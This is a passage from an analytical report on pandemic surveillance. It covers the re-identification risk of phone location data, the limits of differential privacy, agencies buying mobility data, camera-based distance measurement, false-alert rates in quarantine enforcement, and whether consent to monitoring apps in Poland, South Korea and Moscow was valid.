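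A few location points can single out most people even in a dataset covering a whole country, though less easily than in a smaller one. Using their own model, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, estimated that four points would single out 93 per cent of 60 million people. The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam had estimated only 1 per cent for four points in a dataset of about 20 million. The paper compared his method's predictions with records of a million people. Two points singled out 86 per cent of a sample of 200,000, from which his method predicts 30 per cent for the full million. The actual figure was about 70 per cent.

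That last figure depends on the model, but the researchers also proved a lower bound of 22 per cent, assuming that people's traces are independent. A United Nations humanitarian data centre treats 5 per cent as the highest acceptable risk. All these percentages measure how many people are unique. To name them, an attacker still needs the file and the four points.

*YJMob100K* describes a Japanese dataset of 100,000 people that rounds positions to 500-metre squares and times to half-hours, and conceals the city and the dates. Other researchers recovered the real locations and dates, according to *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025), but for ethical reasons did not go on to identify individuals. Deleting the codes that link each person's trips isn't a complete remedy either. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks* (2025) presents a way to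 sort the separate trips by person again, using assumptions about daily routines. On data from Berlin and Beijing, four random points were then enough to re-identify a significant share of people's trips.

### Attacks on the counts themselves

Counts of phones are much safer than location traces, but a minimum group size does not make them completely safe. Suppose an agency publishes only counts of at least 20 phones. One table reports 24 phones in a district, and another reports 25 phones in the same district plus an outlying farm. Both counts meet the minimum, but subtracting one from the other shows that one phone was at the farm.

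A more general attack tries to determine whether a particular person is in the data. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (Guan, Cretu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who knows some of the target's movements but otherwise has only the published counts. The attacker uses the counts to estimate general patterns, such as how busy each place is, and generates thousands of realistic traces from them. The attacker then combines these traces into many practice tables of counts, adds the target's real movements to half of them, and trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. Finally, the classifier predicts whether the published table includes the target.

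The researchers scored the attack by how often it ranked a person who was in the data above one who was not, so guessing would score 0.5. On unprotected counts of 1,000 people, it scored 0.99. It stayed above 0.9 under common protections, including suppressing small counts and adding moderate noise. With that noise, it still scored 0.84 on phone records when the attacker knew only a tenth of the target's visits.

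If a health ministry published movement counts for people in isolation, anyone who worked out that a person was included would learn that the person was infected. Learning that someone's phone is counted in a city's totals does no harm. It is also harder to tell whether someone is included in a larger group, where one person changes the totals less, so this attack is more worrying for a count of isolated patients than for Google's figures for a large county.

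### Noise and the meaning of epsilon

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about one person. Take two datasets that are identical except that one includes a particular person's data. A method satisfies the definition if, for every set of results S,

Pr(result in S, with the person) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result in S, without the person)

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0 the result would be equally likely either way and would reveal nothing, and larger values protect less.

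Google achieved this by adding Laplace noise, whose probability density at x is proportional to exp(−ε|x|) for a simple count. Suppose 300 tracked people went to a park if one particular resident is left out, and 301 if that resident is included. The probability of publishing a figure y is proportional to exp(−ε|y − 300|) in the first case and exp(−ε|y − 301|) in the second. The distances from y to 300 and 301 differ by at most one, so neither probability can be more than e^ε times the other.

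An attacker who starts with a 50 per cent belief that the resident was there can therefore end up with a certainty of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε):

| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.22 | 55% |
| 0.66 | 66% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 2.64 | 93% |
| 7 | 99.9% |

When one person's data affects several results, the ε values add up, so an ε means little unless it comes with a statement of how much of that person's data it covers. In Google's pandemic reports, a visit to a park affected a county figure with ε = 0.22 and state and national figures with ε = 0.11 each, for a total of 0.44. Google counted at most four such visits per person per day at each level, which brings the total to 1.76. Time at home and time at work added 0.44 each, so the total for one person's day was 2.64. A week would total about 18.

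An earlier Google dataset recorded weekly trips between areas by 300 million Google Maps users. It was published with the claim that an attacker's certainty could improve on a random guess by at most 16 per cent (ε = 0.66). Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye (2022) objected in *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice* that this protected a single trip rather than a person. One of the three had made 32 different trips in a typical week, and in their simulation an attacker could be 95.4 per cent certain that this person was in the data. Allowing for up to 70 different trips a week, they put the total ε at 46.2.

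In *Reply to*, Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues (2022) accepted that they should have been more specific about what the guarantee covered. They maintained that the data were anonymous for practical purposes, because areas of 1.3 square kilometres would merge some of those 32 trips and because no real attacker knows everybody else's movements. Houssiau and colleagues had also called such an attacker probably unrealistic. Both sides therefore agreed on the mathematics, and the critics were right that the public had been told the guarantee protected people when it protected only trips.

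Google's pandemic reports fixed part of this problem by limiting privacy loss per person per day. *Releasing Large-Scale Human Mobility Histograms with Differential Privacy* (2024) reports a privacy-loss limit (ε) of about 2 for a person's full week of data, in a test on hundreds of millions of users. Its method keeps the raw trip data on users' phones, which scale down each person's contribution before sending anything. *Anonymization*, a review of the field, concludes that most uses of differential privacy have been too weak to rule out every attack in theory but may still offer good protection in practice.

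### Canada's public health agency and the telecom data

In April 2020 the Communications Research Centre, a Canadian government laboratory, told the federal privacy commissioner's office that it planned to use TELUS data to study matters such as compliance with physical-distancing orders. The laboratory declined a formal review (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2022). The Public Health Agency of Canada, for which it was working, thought the Privacy Act did not apply because the data was aggregated and contained no names.

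Five people from the laboratory and two from the agency could look at coded records of 9 million devices, but only on TELUS's own platform. They could export only totals covering at least 24 hours, a census subdivision and 20 devices. The agency also bought app-based figures from BlueDot, which got its data from a Canadian weather app business and an American data seller, Veraset.

Few people noticed until December 2021, when the agency advertised for a supplier of more of this data. After press coverage, 12 people complained to the commissioner that the agency had secretly collected data on 33 million devices. The agency said it had relied on data from just under 14 million people.

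The commissioner had to decide whether the data were personal information, which under Canadian law means there is a "serious possibility" that someone could identify an individual from them. The commissioner held that removing identifiers is not enough for mobility data, citing the finding that four location points single out 95 per cent of people. But the agency had also agreed by contract not to re-identify anyone, restricted access to a few employees and received only grouped figures. In May 2023 the commissioner concluded that these measures together brought the risk of identification below the threshold, and found the complaints not well-founded.

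The conclusion is convincing for the TELUS data but less so for BlueDot's, because until January 2022 BlueDot left out only figures based on fewer than five measurements. The commissioner's report cites government guidance that suggests a minimum of 10 for less sensitive data and 20 for more sensitive data, and an expert threshold of 11 from a court case. On 17 January 2022, four days after a parliamentary committee voted to study the programme, the agency asked BlueDot to raise its minimum to 20. The investigation also did not settle whether the companies had collected the location data lawfully.

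The commissioner was more critical of how little the agency had told the public. The government pointed to a web page with 1.7 million visitors and to a news release about its support for BlueDot, but the release did not mention that BlueDot would use mobility data. Daniel Therrien, the commissioner when the complaints arrived, said that most of the people whose data the agency used did not know it was doing so. The Act did not require more openness because it does not apply to information that is not personal. The parliamentary committee concluded in May 2022 that the rules did not deal adequately with non-personal data, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Report on government access to mobility data*.

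### The US CDC buys SafeGraph data

SafeGraph gave away much of its data early in the pandemic, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used them to study social distancing. In 2021 the agency paid $420,000 for a year's access. In May 2022 the journalist Joseph Cox reported in Vice on internal documents about the purchase. Staff had called the data critical for "hourly monitoring of activity in curfew zones". They also listed possible uses, such as measuring compliance with border closures and night curfews, tracking visits to schools, and examining whether public policy on the Navajo Nation, a Native American territory, had worked. The agency had cited COVID-19 to get the data faster but meant to use them for other purposes too, according to The Week's *The CDC reportedly monitored the location data of millions of phones*.

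Two days after the article appeared, Senator Ron Johnson wrote to the agency's director to ask who had approved the purchase, which other companies supplied location data and whether the agency had monitored Americans in any other way (Office of Senator Ron Johnson, 2022). The American privacy group EPIC added in *Sen. Johnson Asks CDC Why It Bought Location Data* (2022) that Google had banned SafeGraph from its app store and that many of the planned uses focused on children, religious groups and Native people.

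Vice's headline was that the CDC had tracked millions of phones to see whether Americans obeyed lockdown orders. An extract from the article in Slashdot's *CDC Tracked Millions of Phones* (2022) shows that the data were aggregated, so they could not have been a practical way to find a person who broke a curfew. The stronger complaint is that aggregated data can make a small community look disobedient without identifying anyone. A percentage for the Navajo Nation, for example, would not show how far people had to travel for food or work. If the lower coverage that Coston and colleagues found in North Carolina also held for the Navajo Nation, the figures would have been least reliable for one of the communities the agency singled out.

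### Cameras that measure distance

Phone data show how many people went somewhere but not how close together they stood. In 2020 several research teams and companies tried to measure that distance with cameras. Unlike face identification, the software does not need to establish anyone's identity. A neural network finds the people in an image and draws a box around each, and a second program estimates the distances between the boxes.

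The second step is difficult because a gap of 100 pixels may be one metre near the camera and ten metres far away. One solution is to calibrate the camera. An operator marks four points on the ground whose real positions are known, such as the corners of a crossing, and the program works out how to convert any pixel position (x, y) into a position (X, Y) on the ground:

X = (ax + by + c)/(gx + hy + 1)
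Y = (dx + ey + f)/(gx + hy + 1)

The formulas have eight unknown numbers, and each marked point gives two equations, so four points are enough. The program then measures from the spot where each person's feet touch the ground. An operator has to mark the points for every camera, and again if the camera moves.

Ghodgaonkar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Worldwide Social Distancing through Large-Scale Computer Vision*, had far too many cameras for that. Their program searched the web and found 30,702 public cameras, which governments, schools and private owners had put online. After removing frozen feeds and useless views, such as the night sky, they analysed 11,140 of them from April to August 2020. To estimate distance without calibration, they assumed that everyone was 5.4 feet (1.65 metres) tall and standing upright, so that a person's box served as a ruler. For each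 pair they computed

closeness = (area of smaller box ÷ area of larger box) × (average box height ÷ distance between box centres)

The first factor shrinks the score when one person is much further from the camera than the other. If two people have boxes 100 pixels tall with centres 80 pixels apart, the score is 1.25, and the estimated distance between them is 4.3 feet. If the second box were only half as tall and half as wide, the score would drop below 0.25, because that person would be standing well behind the first.

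The researchers wanted to flag pairs closer than 6 feet and set the limit at 6 ÷ 5.4 = 1.11. But the score rises as people get closer, so the limit should have been 5.4 ÷ 6 = 0.9. The published limit flags only pairs within about 4.9 feet, so it would miss a pair 5.4 feet apart, which scores 1.

The person detector also made errors. It had scored 84.1 out of 100 for average precision on the images its developers used, but only 61.3 on a sample from the public cameras. It mistook road barriers and two figures printed on a banner for people. The researchers argued that steady errors matter little for trends, which is reasonable as long as each camera's view stays the same. In France, activity clearly increased after confinement ended on 11 May. In the United States as a whole, they found no clear response to stay-at-home orders. Most of the cameras pointed at roads, and the team collected only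 about five images or clips a day from each, so the absence of a trend is weak evidence that people ignored the orders.

In *Monitoring COVID-19 social distancing with person detection and tracking*, Punn, Sonbhadra and colleagues (2020) analysed video from a single street in Oxford. Their system gave each person an identifying number, followed them from frame to frame, and estimated distances from the position and size of the box drawn around each person. They summarised the results in a violation index for the scene. Following people over time could distinguish two strangers passing each other from two people standing together for ten minutes, which a single photo cannot do.

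Neither method can distinguish strangers from a family. Two parents walking with two children form six pairs, and the software could flag all six even though no rule requires them to keep apart. Ghodgaonkar and colleagues acknowledged that the true number of violations was probably lower than their count, and that nobody could tell whether a group shared a home "without invading privacy". A system could check by recognising faces and looking up addresses, but it would then have to identify everyone in the street to learn whether a few were standing too close. The error is likely to be especially common in lockdown, when most people who go out together share a home.

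The counting itself can also intrude on private life. The researchers illustrated crowding with two scenes. One was a gathering in a back garden in Tacoma, Washington, which they found through a weather website. The other showed police officers in New York standing closer together than the pedestrians around them.

### Police drones

Drones let police look for crowds in places without fixed cameras. Punn and colleagues reported in 2020 that some police forces were using drones and surveillance cameras to find mass gatherings and then dispersing them. The police do not need to know anyone's name to do this, and officers who arrive can see whether the group is a crowd or a large family, so a person filmed by mistake faces a conversation rather than an automatic fine. However, a drone can fly over walls and gardens, and a low flight or a good zoom lens can record faces clearly enough to identify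 people later, a risk that French judges considered when they ruled on police drones.

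## How many alerts are false

Officers responding to a drone's crowd alert may find only a large family. The share of alerts that are false depends partly on the accuracy of the technology, but even more on how many people are breaking the rules. If very few are, a system that wrongly flags only one compliant person in a hundred can still produce alerts that are almost all false.

### The arithmetic of rare breaches

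The *false alarm rate*, f, is the share of compliant people who wrongly set off an alert, here in one day. The *detection rate*, d, is the share of people breaking the order who set one off. The *base rate*, b, is the share of everyone monitored who is breaking the order. The *positive predictive value*, or PPV, is the share of alerts that correspond to a real breach:

PPV = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

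The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct. A developer can measure the false alarm rate in a trial with volunteers who stay at home, but calculating the PPV also requires knowing how many people really go out.

In South Korea, Ryu and colleagues found a median of 36,561 people in quarantine and 6 recorded breaches a day. Suppose that an app detects all six and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others each day. It then raises 366 false alerts a day, so only 6 of its 372 alerts, or 1.6 per cent, are correct. If police use the same app to check 500 people, 50 of whom are away from home, they get 50 correct alerts and four or five false ones, so about 92 per cent are correct.

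The reason is easier to see with odds instead of percentages:

odds that an alert is right = b/(1 − b) × d/f

In both cases the app detects every breach and wrongly flags one compliant person in a hundred, so d/f is 100 and an alert multiplies the odds of a breach by 100. In the Korean example the odds start at 1 to about 6,100 and rise to only about 1 to 61. In the spot check they start at 1 to 9 and rise to about 11 to 1.

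The table assumes that the system detects every breach:

| Setting | People checked | Breaking the order | False alarm rate | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean quarantine | 36,561 | 6 | 1% | 366 | 1.6% |
| Ten times as many breaches | 36,561 | 60 | 1% | 365 | 14% |
| A tenth of the false alarms | 36,561 | 6 | 0.1% | 37 | 14% |
| Spot check | 500 | 50 | 1% | 4.5 | 92% |
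| Street cameras | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1% | 9,999 | 1% |

The second row matters because officials never record every breach. Even if ten times as many Koreans went out as the records show, six in seven alerts would still be false. Better detection would hardly help, since catching all six breaches instead of three would raise the PPV only from 0.8 to 1.6 per cent. For half the alerts to be right, the app could wrongly flag only about one in 6,100 compliant people each day.

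The last row applies the citywide camera search to a million faces a day. The search compares each face against a list of 10,000 people and wrongly flags about 1 per cent of passers-by. If 100 of those faces belong to people who should be at home, the search produces about 10,000 false alerts and 100 correct ones. A stricter threshold might cut the false alerts to 100 but miss 30 of the 100 people, and 41 per cent of the alerts would then be right. For 90 per cent of alerts to be right while still finding 70 people, the software could make only about one false match in 1.3 billion comparisons.

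For someone who stays indoors throughout a quarantine, every camera sighting is false. Of the records that Anna Kuznetsova obtained in Moscow, 71 per cent were correct, but she was presumably going about the city as usual, so the cameras had many chances to record her correctly.

### Israel's spot checks

The best field record comes from Israel, where police checked the phones of people who should have been in quarantine. Bob's *Knesset blocks police from getting addresses without court order* reports figures that the police technology director, Aya Gorsky, gave to a committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. From 26 March to 18 April 2020 the police located 7,228 people. They found 6,308 where they should have been and 920, or 12.7 per cent, somewhere else, and then began physical checks on the 920. According to The Algemeiner's *Israel Suspends Cellphone-Tracking for Coronavirus Quarantine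 Enforcement*, police chose people to check at random from a list of 13,500 supplied by the health ministry, which believed that 15 per cent of those confined were breaking the order.

Gorsky described all 920 as violators, but the press reports do not say how many of them officers confirmed as absent. Police let some off with a warning if they went straight back. Others were in quarantine but had moved to another address without telling the ministry. They had broken a rule but were still staying apart from others. The phone locations were right and the list was out of date, so these alerts were false only if a breach means mixing with other people rather than being at the wrong address.

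Without the results of the physical checks, the PPV can't be calculated, and it could vary widely. If the police method wrongly placed 1 per cent of compliant people elsewhere, about 64 of the 920 alerts would have been false, giving a PPV of 93 per cent. At 5 per cent, about 330 would have been false, and the PPV would have been 64 per cent. At 10 per cent, it would have been below 25 per cent.

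The Jerusalem Post reports that in a second set of checks, which did not rely on phones, officers visited 200 of about 3,000 sick people and found 19 of them, or 9.5 per cent, breaking the rules. With so few visits, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 14 per cent, which includes the 12.7 per cent from the phones. If 9.5 per cent of the 7,228 were also away, about three in four phone alerts were right. This is a rough guide, since people who know they are infected may behave differently from people who were merely exposed, and the police may not have chosen the 200 at random.

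The Israeli share is about 800 times Korea's daily rate, mostly because Korean officials counted recorded breaches, while the Israeli police counted phones in the wrong place before anyone had checked in person. The Korean figure is too low to serve as a base rate, and the Israeli figure is probably too high. An agency can make its alerts look much better or worse depending on which one it uses.

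The police also reported 203 arrests for breaking quarantine. That is 22 per cent of 920, but it is not a PPV. The Algemeiner reports that police often used phone location to track these people down, while the BBC reports that they identified only some of them that way. Police obtained a court's permission to use phone data in such pursuits, which suggests that they sometimes located a person they already suspected rather than starting from a random check. Others who broke the rules received a warning or one of 254 fines instead. The arrests are evidence that some people were breaking quarantine and that phone data helped to find some of them, but they don't show how many of the 920 were at home or how many of the 6,308 had gone out without their phones. The committee that heard these figures blocked an extension of the police power a few days later.

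### Taiwan's 1 per cent

Jyan Hong-wei told Quartz in spring 2020 that only about 1 per cent of the electronic fence's alerts were false. That would mean a positive predictive value (PPV) of 99 per cent, which is very different from a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. About 55,000 people were in home quarantine at the time, so a system that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them each day would have raised about 550 false alerts a day, whereas 1 per cent of alerts could be only a handful.

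The claim can be tested against the number of people Taiwan punished. Lo and colleagues count 720 penalties among 175,720 people in quarantine. At 14 days each, these people spent about 2.46 million days in quarantine, which makes 293 penalties per million person-days. If every correct alert led to a penalty and every penalty came from an alert, 99 correct alerts for each false one would mean

293 ÷ 99 ≈ 3 false alerts per million person-days

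A rate of three false alerts per million person-days would mean about seven among all 175,720 people, including Milo Hsieh, the student whose battery died. At one position estimate every ten minutes, a million person-days contain more than a hundred million estimates, even leaving out the night hours. Some of those estimates are wrong by hundreds of metres, so a total of only three false alerts is not credible.

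The claim fails even if we use the highest daily violation rate on record. *臺灣 COVID-19 居家檢疫措施與成果* (王, 陳 and colleagues, 2024), a review by staff of Taiwan's disease control agency, puts that rate at 0.35 per cent of those in quarantine, which would allow only 35 false alerts per million person-days. Local officials had reported 24,140 faulty alerts by mid-September 2021, when the fence had covered 808,576 people according to the Control Yuan. That is about 2,100 per million person-days, and it includes only the faults that officials reported.

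#### Why the claim may still be true

One explanation is that penalties undercount breaches. Local governments fined people only after confirming that they had left without permission, and someone who went home when the warning text arrived might never have been fined. There would then be many more correct alerts than penalties, and there could also be more false alerts.

Some penalties did not come from alerts. In Changhua County, residents told police they had seen a couple outdoors, and officers traced them with street cameras, the Taipei Times reported. The husband had driven to work, and the wife said she had gone to a drugstore. Mike Lee, the chairman of a publishing company, left his phone at home while he exercised and went to business meetings. He was fined 500,000 Taiwan dollars, about 17,000 US dollars, the Taipei Times (2020) reported. Cases like Lee's do not affect the PPV, which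 excludes breaches that a system misses, so a fence that raised only one alert a year would have a PPV of 100 per cent if that alert was correct.

Officials probably counted an alert as correct if the phone really was off or outside the boundary. People in quarantine were not allowed to switch their phones off, so the alert about Hsieh's dead battery was correct in this sense, although he was in bed at home.

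The Control Yuan's figures fit this reading. Chunghwa Telecom counted 1,657,855 alert texts for the 369,515 of its customers who were covered, or 4.5 each. If that count includes the texts to the person and to all three local offices, the average person set off slightly more than one alert during quarantine, and the five companies together sent about 900,000 alerts. The 24,140 reported faults are 2.7 per cent of those alerts, or 0.7 per cent if every text counts as an alert. Jyan's figure lies between the two, so it is believable as the share of alerts caused by a technical fault.

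The 99 per cent figure cannot plausibly be the share of alerts about people who had left home. Taiwan issued 2,118 fines for breaking home quarantine during the pandemic, about one for every 400 estimated alerts. Alerts repeated during a long absence, but even at four alerts per incident, fewer than one incident in a hundred ended in a fine. Some of the rest were short walks that officials forgave, and many were probably flat batteries or phones switched off for the night. An official told that 99 per cent of alerts were correct could easily conclude that 99 per cent of the people flagged had gone out.

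### Who pays for a false alert

In Taiwan, police followed up alerts in person before anyone received a fine. After a false alert, the person at home lost some sleep or had an unpleasant conversation, and the authority paid for the officers' time. In the Korean example, 372 alerts a day at 15 minutes each would take 93 hours, or a full working day for about a dozen officers. An authority that pays for this time has a good reason to reduce false alerts.

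But a visit is a second test that can also go wrong. Suppose that 5 per cent of people who are at home fail to answer the door, because they are asleep or in the bath. After one visit to each of the 372 addresses, officers would have had no answer from 6 people who were out and 18 who were at home. If an unanswered door were enough for a fine, three-quarters of the fines would be wrong. A second visit would reduce the 18 to about one, if the reason for not answering had passed. It would not help someone who is deaf or whose doorbell is broken.

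Officials may also check alerts less carefully when almost all of them are false. With about 61 false alerts for each real one, an official who dismissed every alert without looking would be right more than 98 per cent of the time.

An automatic fine moves the cost of an error to the person wrongly flagged. If South Korea had fined people without a visit, as Moscow did, its false alerts would have led to 366 wrongful fines a day. Over a fortnight, 13 per cent of the people who never left home would have received at least one. The authority spends nothing on each mistake and collects the money, so it has little reason to look for faults. For 99 in 100 automatic fines to be right at Korea's recorded breach rate, a system would have to wrongly flag fewer than two compliant people in a million each day. Even then, those people would have to pay or appeal.

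## Whether people under orders could consent

Many of the people harmed by false alerts had formally agreed to the monitoring by pressing a consent button, accepting an app's terms of use or signing a form that a doctor gave them. How freely they agreed depends on what would have happened if they had refused.

### What the law counts as consent

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) applied in Poland throughout the pandemic. Under its definition, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Consent is free only if the person has a real choice and can refuse, or change their mind later, without suffering for it. It is specific if the person agrees to a stated purpose, and informed if they know at least who is using the data and why. It is unambiguous if they give it through a statement or a clear action, so a pre-ticked box does not count.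 Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the organisation must be able to prove that the person agreed.

The regulation's preamble adds that consent is unlikely to be free when a public authority asks for it, because the two sides are so unequal. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, explained this in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). A town may rely on consent to e-mail residents about roadworks, and a state school to print pupils' photographs in its magazine, because people lose nothing important by refusing. Consent is invalid if refusing brings pressure or serious disadvantages, such as substantial extra costs.

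Consent is a poor legal basis for quarantine checks because a person can withdraw it at any time, including just before going out. The authority would then have to stop checking or ignore the withdrawal. Under the GDPR, public authorities can rely on other grounds, including a legal obligation or a task in the public interest. Both require a law, which must be proportionate and can limit who receives the data and how long it is kept. Processing health data, or using software to confirm identity from a person's face, requires a further ground, which can be the control of an epidemic.

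In its *Statement on the processing of personal data* (2020), adopted on 19 March, the week Poland's app appeared, the EDPB said that health authorities with a mandate in national law did not need people's consent during the epidemic. The rules for phone companies' location data were stricter and required anonymity, consent or a special law limited to the emergency. These rules were still in force in October 2026, when EU governments agreed on a negotiating position for amending the GDPR, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

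### Poland's first weeks: an app or a police visit

When Poland launched its Home Quarantine app, Karol Manys, a spokesman for the digital ministry, described it as a choice. People could "either receive unexpected visits from the police, or download this app", he said in AFP's *'Selfie app' to keep track of quarantined Poles* (2020). A leaflet from the Polish police (Policja) advertised the app as a way to send a photo instead of having officers visit.

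There is a good case for offering people in quarantine a choice between the app and police visits. The police were already visiting them, so someone who ignored the app was no worse off than before. A selfie took a minute, and the neighbours did not see a patrol car outside. Users could also ask for food or a psychologist through the app. People could keep the visits if they did not want the state to hold their photograph, or use the app if they were afraid of the police.

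Low take-up suggests that people felt able to refuse. By late March, officials had texted more than 62,000 people to invite them to install the app, and about 14,500, less than a quarter, had logged in, according to Radio Lublin's *Specjalna aplikacja pomoże osobom przebywającym na kwarantannie* (2020). Some had probably only just received the text, but the share would probably have been higher if people had been afraid to refuse.

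Calling this consent is harder to defend. The app's first terms of use, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Regulamin aplikacji „Kwarantanna domowa”*, described use as voluntary. By accepting the terms and activating the app, users agreed in one step to let the ministry process their data and share them with the police, provincial governors and contractors. But the terms also gave the public interest in fighting the epidemic as the legal ground, and they listed a right to object but no right to withdraw consent. Users who joined had to answer every request. Their consent covered the period of quarantine, but the ministry planned to keep the data for six years.

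The ministry did not need consent if its legal basis was the public interest, and asking for it gave people a false idea of their power to refuse. If its legal basis was consent, the terms did not meet the GDPR's requirements.

Users also did not always get what they were offered. Dawn reported that Kamil Pokora, who went into quarantine in Gdańsk after a holiday in Thailand, installed the app while it was voluntary, but the police still checked on him. A later English-language leaflet from the Polish police promised an end to daily visits but warned that officers could still call on people at random.

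Users were also not fully informed. On 20 March Exodus Privacy's *Kwarantanna Domowa* (2020), an automated analysis of the app's code, found the signatures of six trackers, including Facebook Analytics. Their presence does not prove that they sent any data, but the app's terms did not name Facebook among the recipients, so even users who read them in full would not have known to ask about it. Poland's data protection office told reporters that nobody had consulted it about the app.

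Refusing Poland's quarantine app may not have kept a person's location private. On 16 April the country's ombudsman, the Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich, wrote to a minister about information that some phone companies had spent three weeks handing over the locations of people in quarantine, on the prime minister's orders. If that was correct, the transfers began before the app became compulsory and covered people who had chosen police visits instead.

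A government can let people choose how they are monitored without claiming that they consented to monitoring. Poland could have authorised both selfies and visits by law and let people pick the one they minded less. That would have been more honest, because nobody in quarantine could choose to go unchecked.

### South Korea's consent button

South Korean law normally requires consent or a court warrant before anyone collects a person's location. Ko, Park and Lim (2022), in *Data Governance and Trust*, describe the rules as arguably modelled largely on Europe's but stricter about formalities. Under the general data protection law, an organisation must tell people in advance why it is collecting data, what it will collect and how long it will store it. Unless it collects the data online, as an app does, it must also tell them about their right to refuse and any disadvantage of refusing.

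The quarantine app asked users to click a consent button before installation. According to Ko and colleagues, people who refused faced inconvenient manual monitoring or could be turned away at the border, and most people appear to have chosen the app. The three legal scholars doubted whether such an "involuntary agreement" was valid consent.

Manual monitoring meant phone calls and surprise visits, which anyone in quarantine might reasonably expect. This part of the arrangement resembled Poland's. Refusal of entry is far more serious, and it presumably threatened mainly foreigners, since states do not normally turn away their own citizens. A Korean student coming home and a foreign worker on the same flight could therefore press the same button while risking very different things.

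An amendment of 4 March 2020 to the infectious disease law explicitly allowed the authorities to collect location data from people's phones to monitor quarantine. Ko and colleagues write that the app was already in use by then, although the interior ministry released it on 7 March. They may mean an earlier version, or the new power may have taken effect later. Even after the amendment, the OECD described officials as tracking a phone's position "only with the consent of the close contacts". One explanation is that the power to collect location data did not oblige anyone to install an app, and officials still could not compel people who refused.

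Some of the 8.2 per cent of people in quarantine who did not have the app in August 2020 may have lacked a smartphone rather than refused the app. Ko and colleagues report that 95 per cent of Koreans had a smartphone in 2019. If people in quarantine were typical, about 5 per cent of them had no phone that could run the app, which would account for more than half of those without it. Travellers probably own smartphones more often than average, so the share of refusals could be higher.

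For people who had broken quarantine, refusing the wristband had a clearer cost. Those who would not sign the consent form would have to pay 1.4 million won, roughly 1,100 US dollars, for a full two weeks in the government facility. This closely matches the EDPB's example of substantial extra costs, and a European regulator would probably have rejected the signature as valid consent. Officials had asked for consent only because they could not impose the band, and consent protects people least in that situation.

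### Compulsory apps in Poland and Moscow

In Poland, the quarantine app was optional for less than two weeks. From 1 April 2020, a new article in the country's COVID-19 law required people in compulsory quarantine to install the app and use it to confirm that they were complying, according to a municipal notice, Gmina Potęgowo's *Bardzo ważne* (2020). The revised terms of use from the ministry, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, described installation as a statutory duty and warned of a fine or reprimand for people who failed to install or use the app.

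Users still had to accept the terms to activate the app. Anyone who declined broke the law, so pressing "accept" no longer showed what the user wanted. The list of rights still included the right to object, with a note that the ministry could refuse to stop processing the data. The terms still called the checks a "service", but in a letter to the ombudsman that November, Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki (2020) wrote that the app existed mainly to help the authorities monitor people in quarantine.

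The new version also had an "add a housemate" function, which let a user send the police or the sanitary inspectorate the name, identity number and phone number of anyone who shared the home. The user had to tell the housemate about the terms first but did not need the housemate's agreement.

Dropping the claim of consent had some advantages. A published law now set out who had to use the app and who did not, so people could argue about the duty in public or in court. In April the ombudsman (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich) did so, reporting that worried citizens had written in. The ombudsman accepted the duty to quarantine but insisted that the state's tools meet the constitutional standard for privacy.

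In Moscow, patients signed a form committing them to use the Social Monitoring app, and doctors had the people living with them sign it too. They had no real choice, because refusing could lead to forced hospitalisation. According to Human Rights Watch, the form did not explain how to use the app or what could lead to a fine. The app had access to calls, the camera and the phone's sensors as well as its location, and Human Rights Watch could not see why it needed all of this access.

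Such a signature can at most prove that a patient received the order, and here it was weak proof even of that. If patients had known that a missed request meant a fine, they could have left their phones on full volume overnight or asked a relative to listen for them. Poland's terms, by contrast, stated that users had 20 minutes to respond and that the system would report a failure. The first version also gave the permitted distance from the address, 100 metres. Knowing the rules helps people who cannot refuse monitoring avoid punishment for breaches they did not commit.

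Irina Karabulatova, the bedridden professor whose fines the city later cancelled, noticed the line about the app and asked the doctor why someone who could not leave the house would need it. The doctor thought the app was probably unnecessary but said the form still needed a signature. Karabulatova signed, tried several times without success to install the app, and received a fine.

### People who could not use the app

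Polish law exempted blind and partially sighted people from using the app. It also exempted anyone who declared that they did not use a phone or had no device that could run the app, according to *Obowiązkowa aplikacja „Kwarantanna Domowa”*, a notice from Powiat Limanowski, a county in southern Poland. The declaration had to acknowledge criminal liability for a false statement.

The app needed Android 6.0 or iOS 10.3, satellite positioning, an internet connection and a camera of at least five megapixels. Someone with an old handset had to work out whether it qualified and then sign a declaration under threat of prosecution. According to official guidance on gov.pl, the declaration had to go to the police or the county sanitary inspector. The instructions for filing it online had at least nine steps and required a login, although some people without a smartphone might not have used the internet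 at all. People could also e-mail the declaration or give a paper copy to a police officer. The paper copy was probably easiest for someone confined at home, provided that an officer came.

An exemption removed the risk of a fine but did not give people the choice that others had in March. A blind person who would have preferred the app to police visits could not easily frame a selfie, and the exemption did not make the app usable. The police could still visit exempt people, although the government had advertised the app as a way to avoid such visits. Exempt people also had to find another way to ask for the food and counselling that users could request through the app.

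The terms limited the exemptions to these groups, which left out people who had a good phone but could not manage the tasks, for example because of dementia, and people who could not read Polish. When the compulsory rule began, Japan's embassy in Poland warned its citizens that they could download the app and log in using English, but the instructions after login were only in Polish. The helpline could not say when a full English version would be ready. A newcomer who did not understand a task had 20 minutes to get it translated before the system reported a breach. Information in a language the person cannot read would not satisfy the GDPR's test of informed consent, but by April nobody was relying on consent, so the test no longer protected these people.

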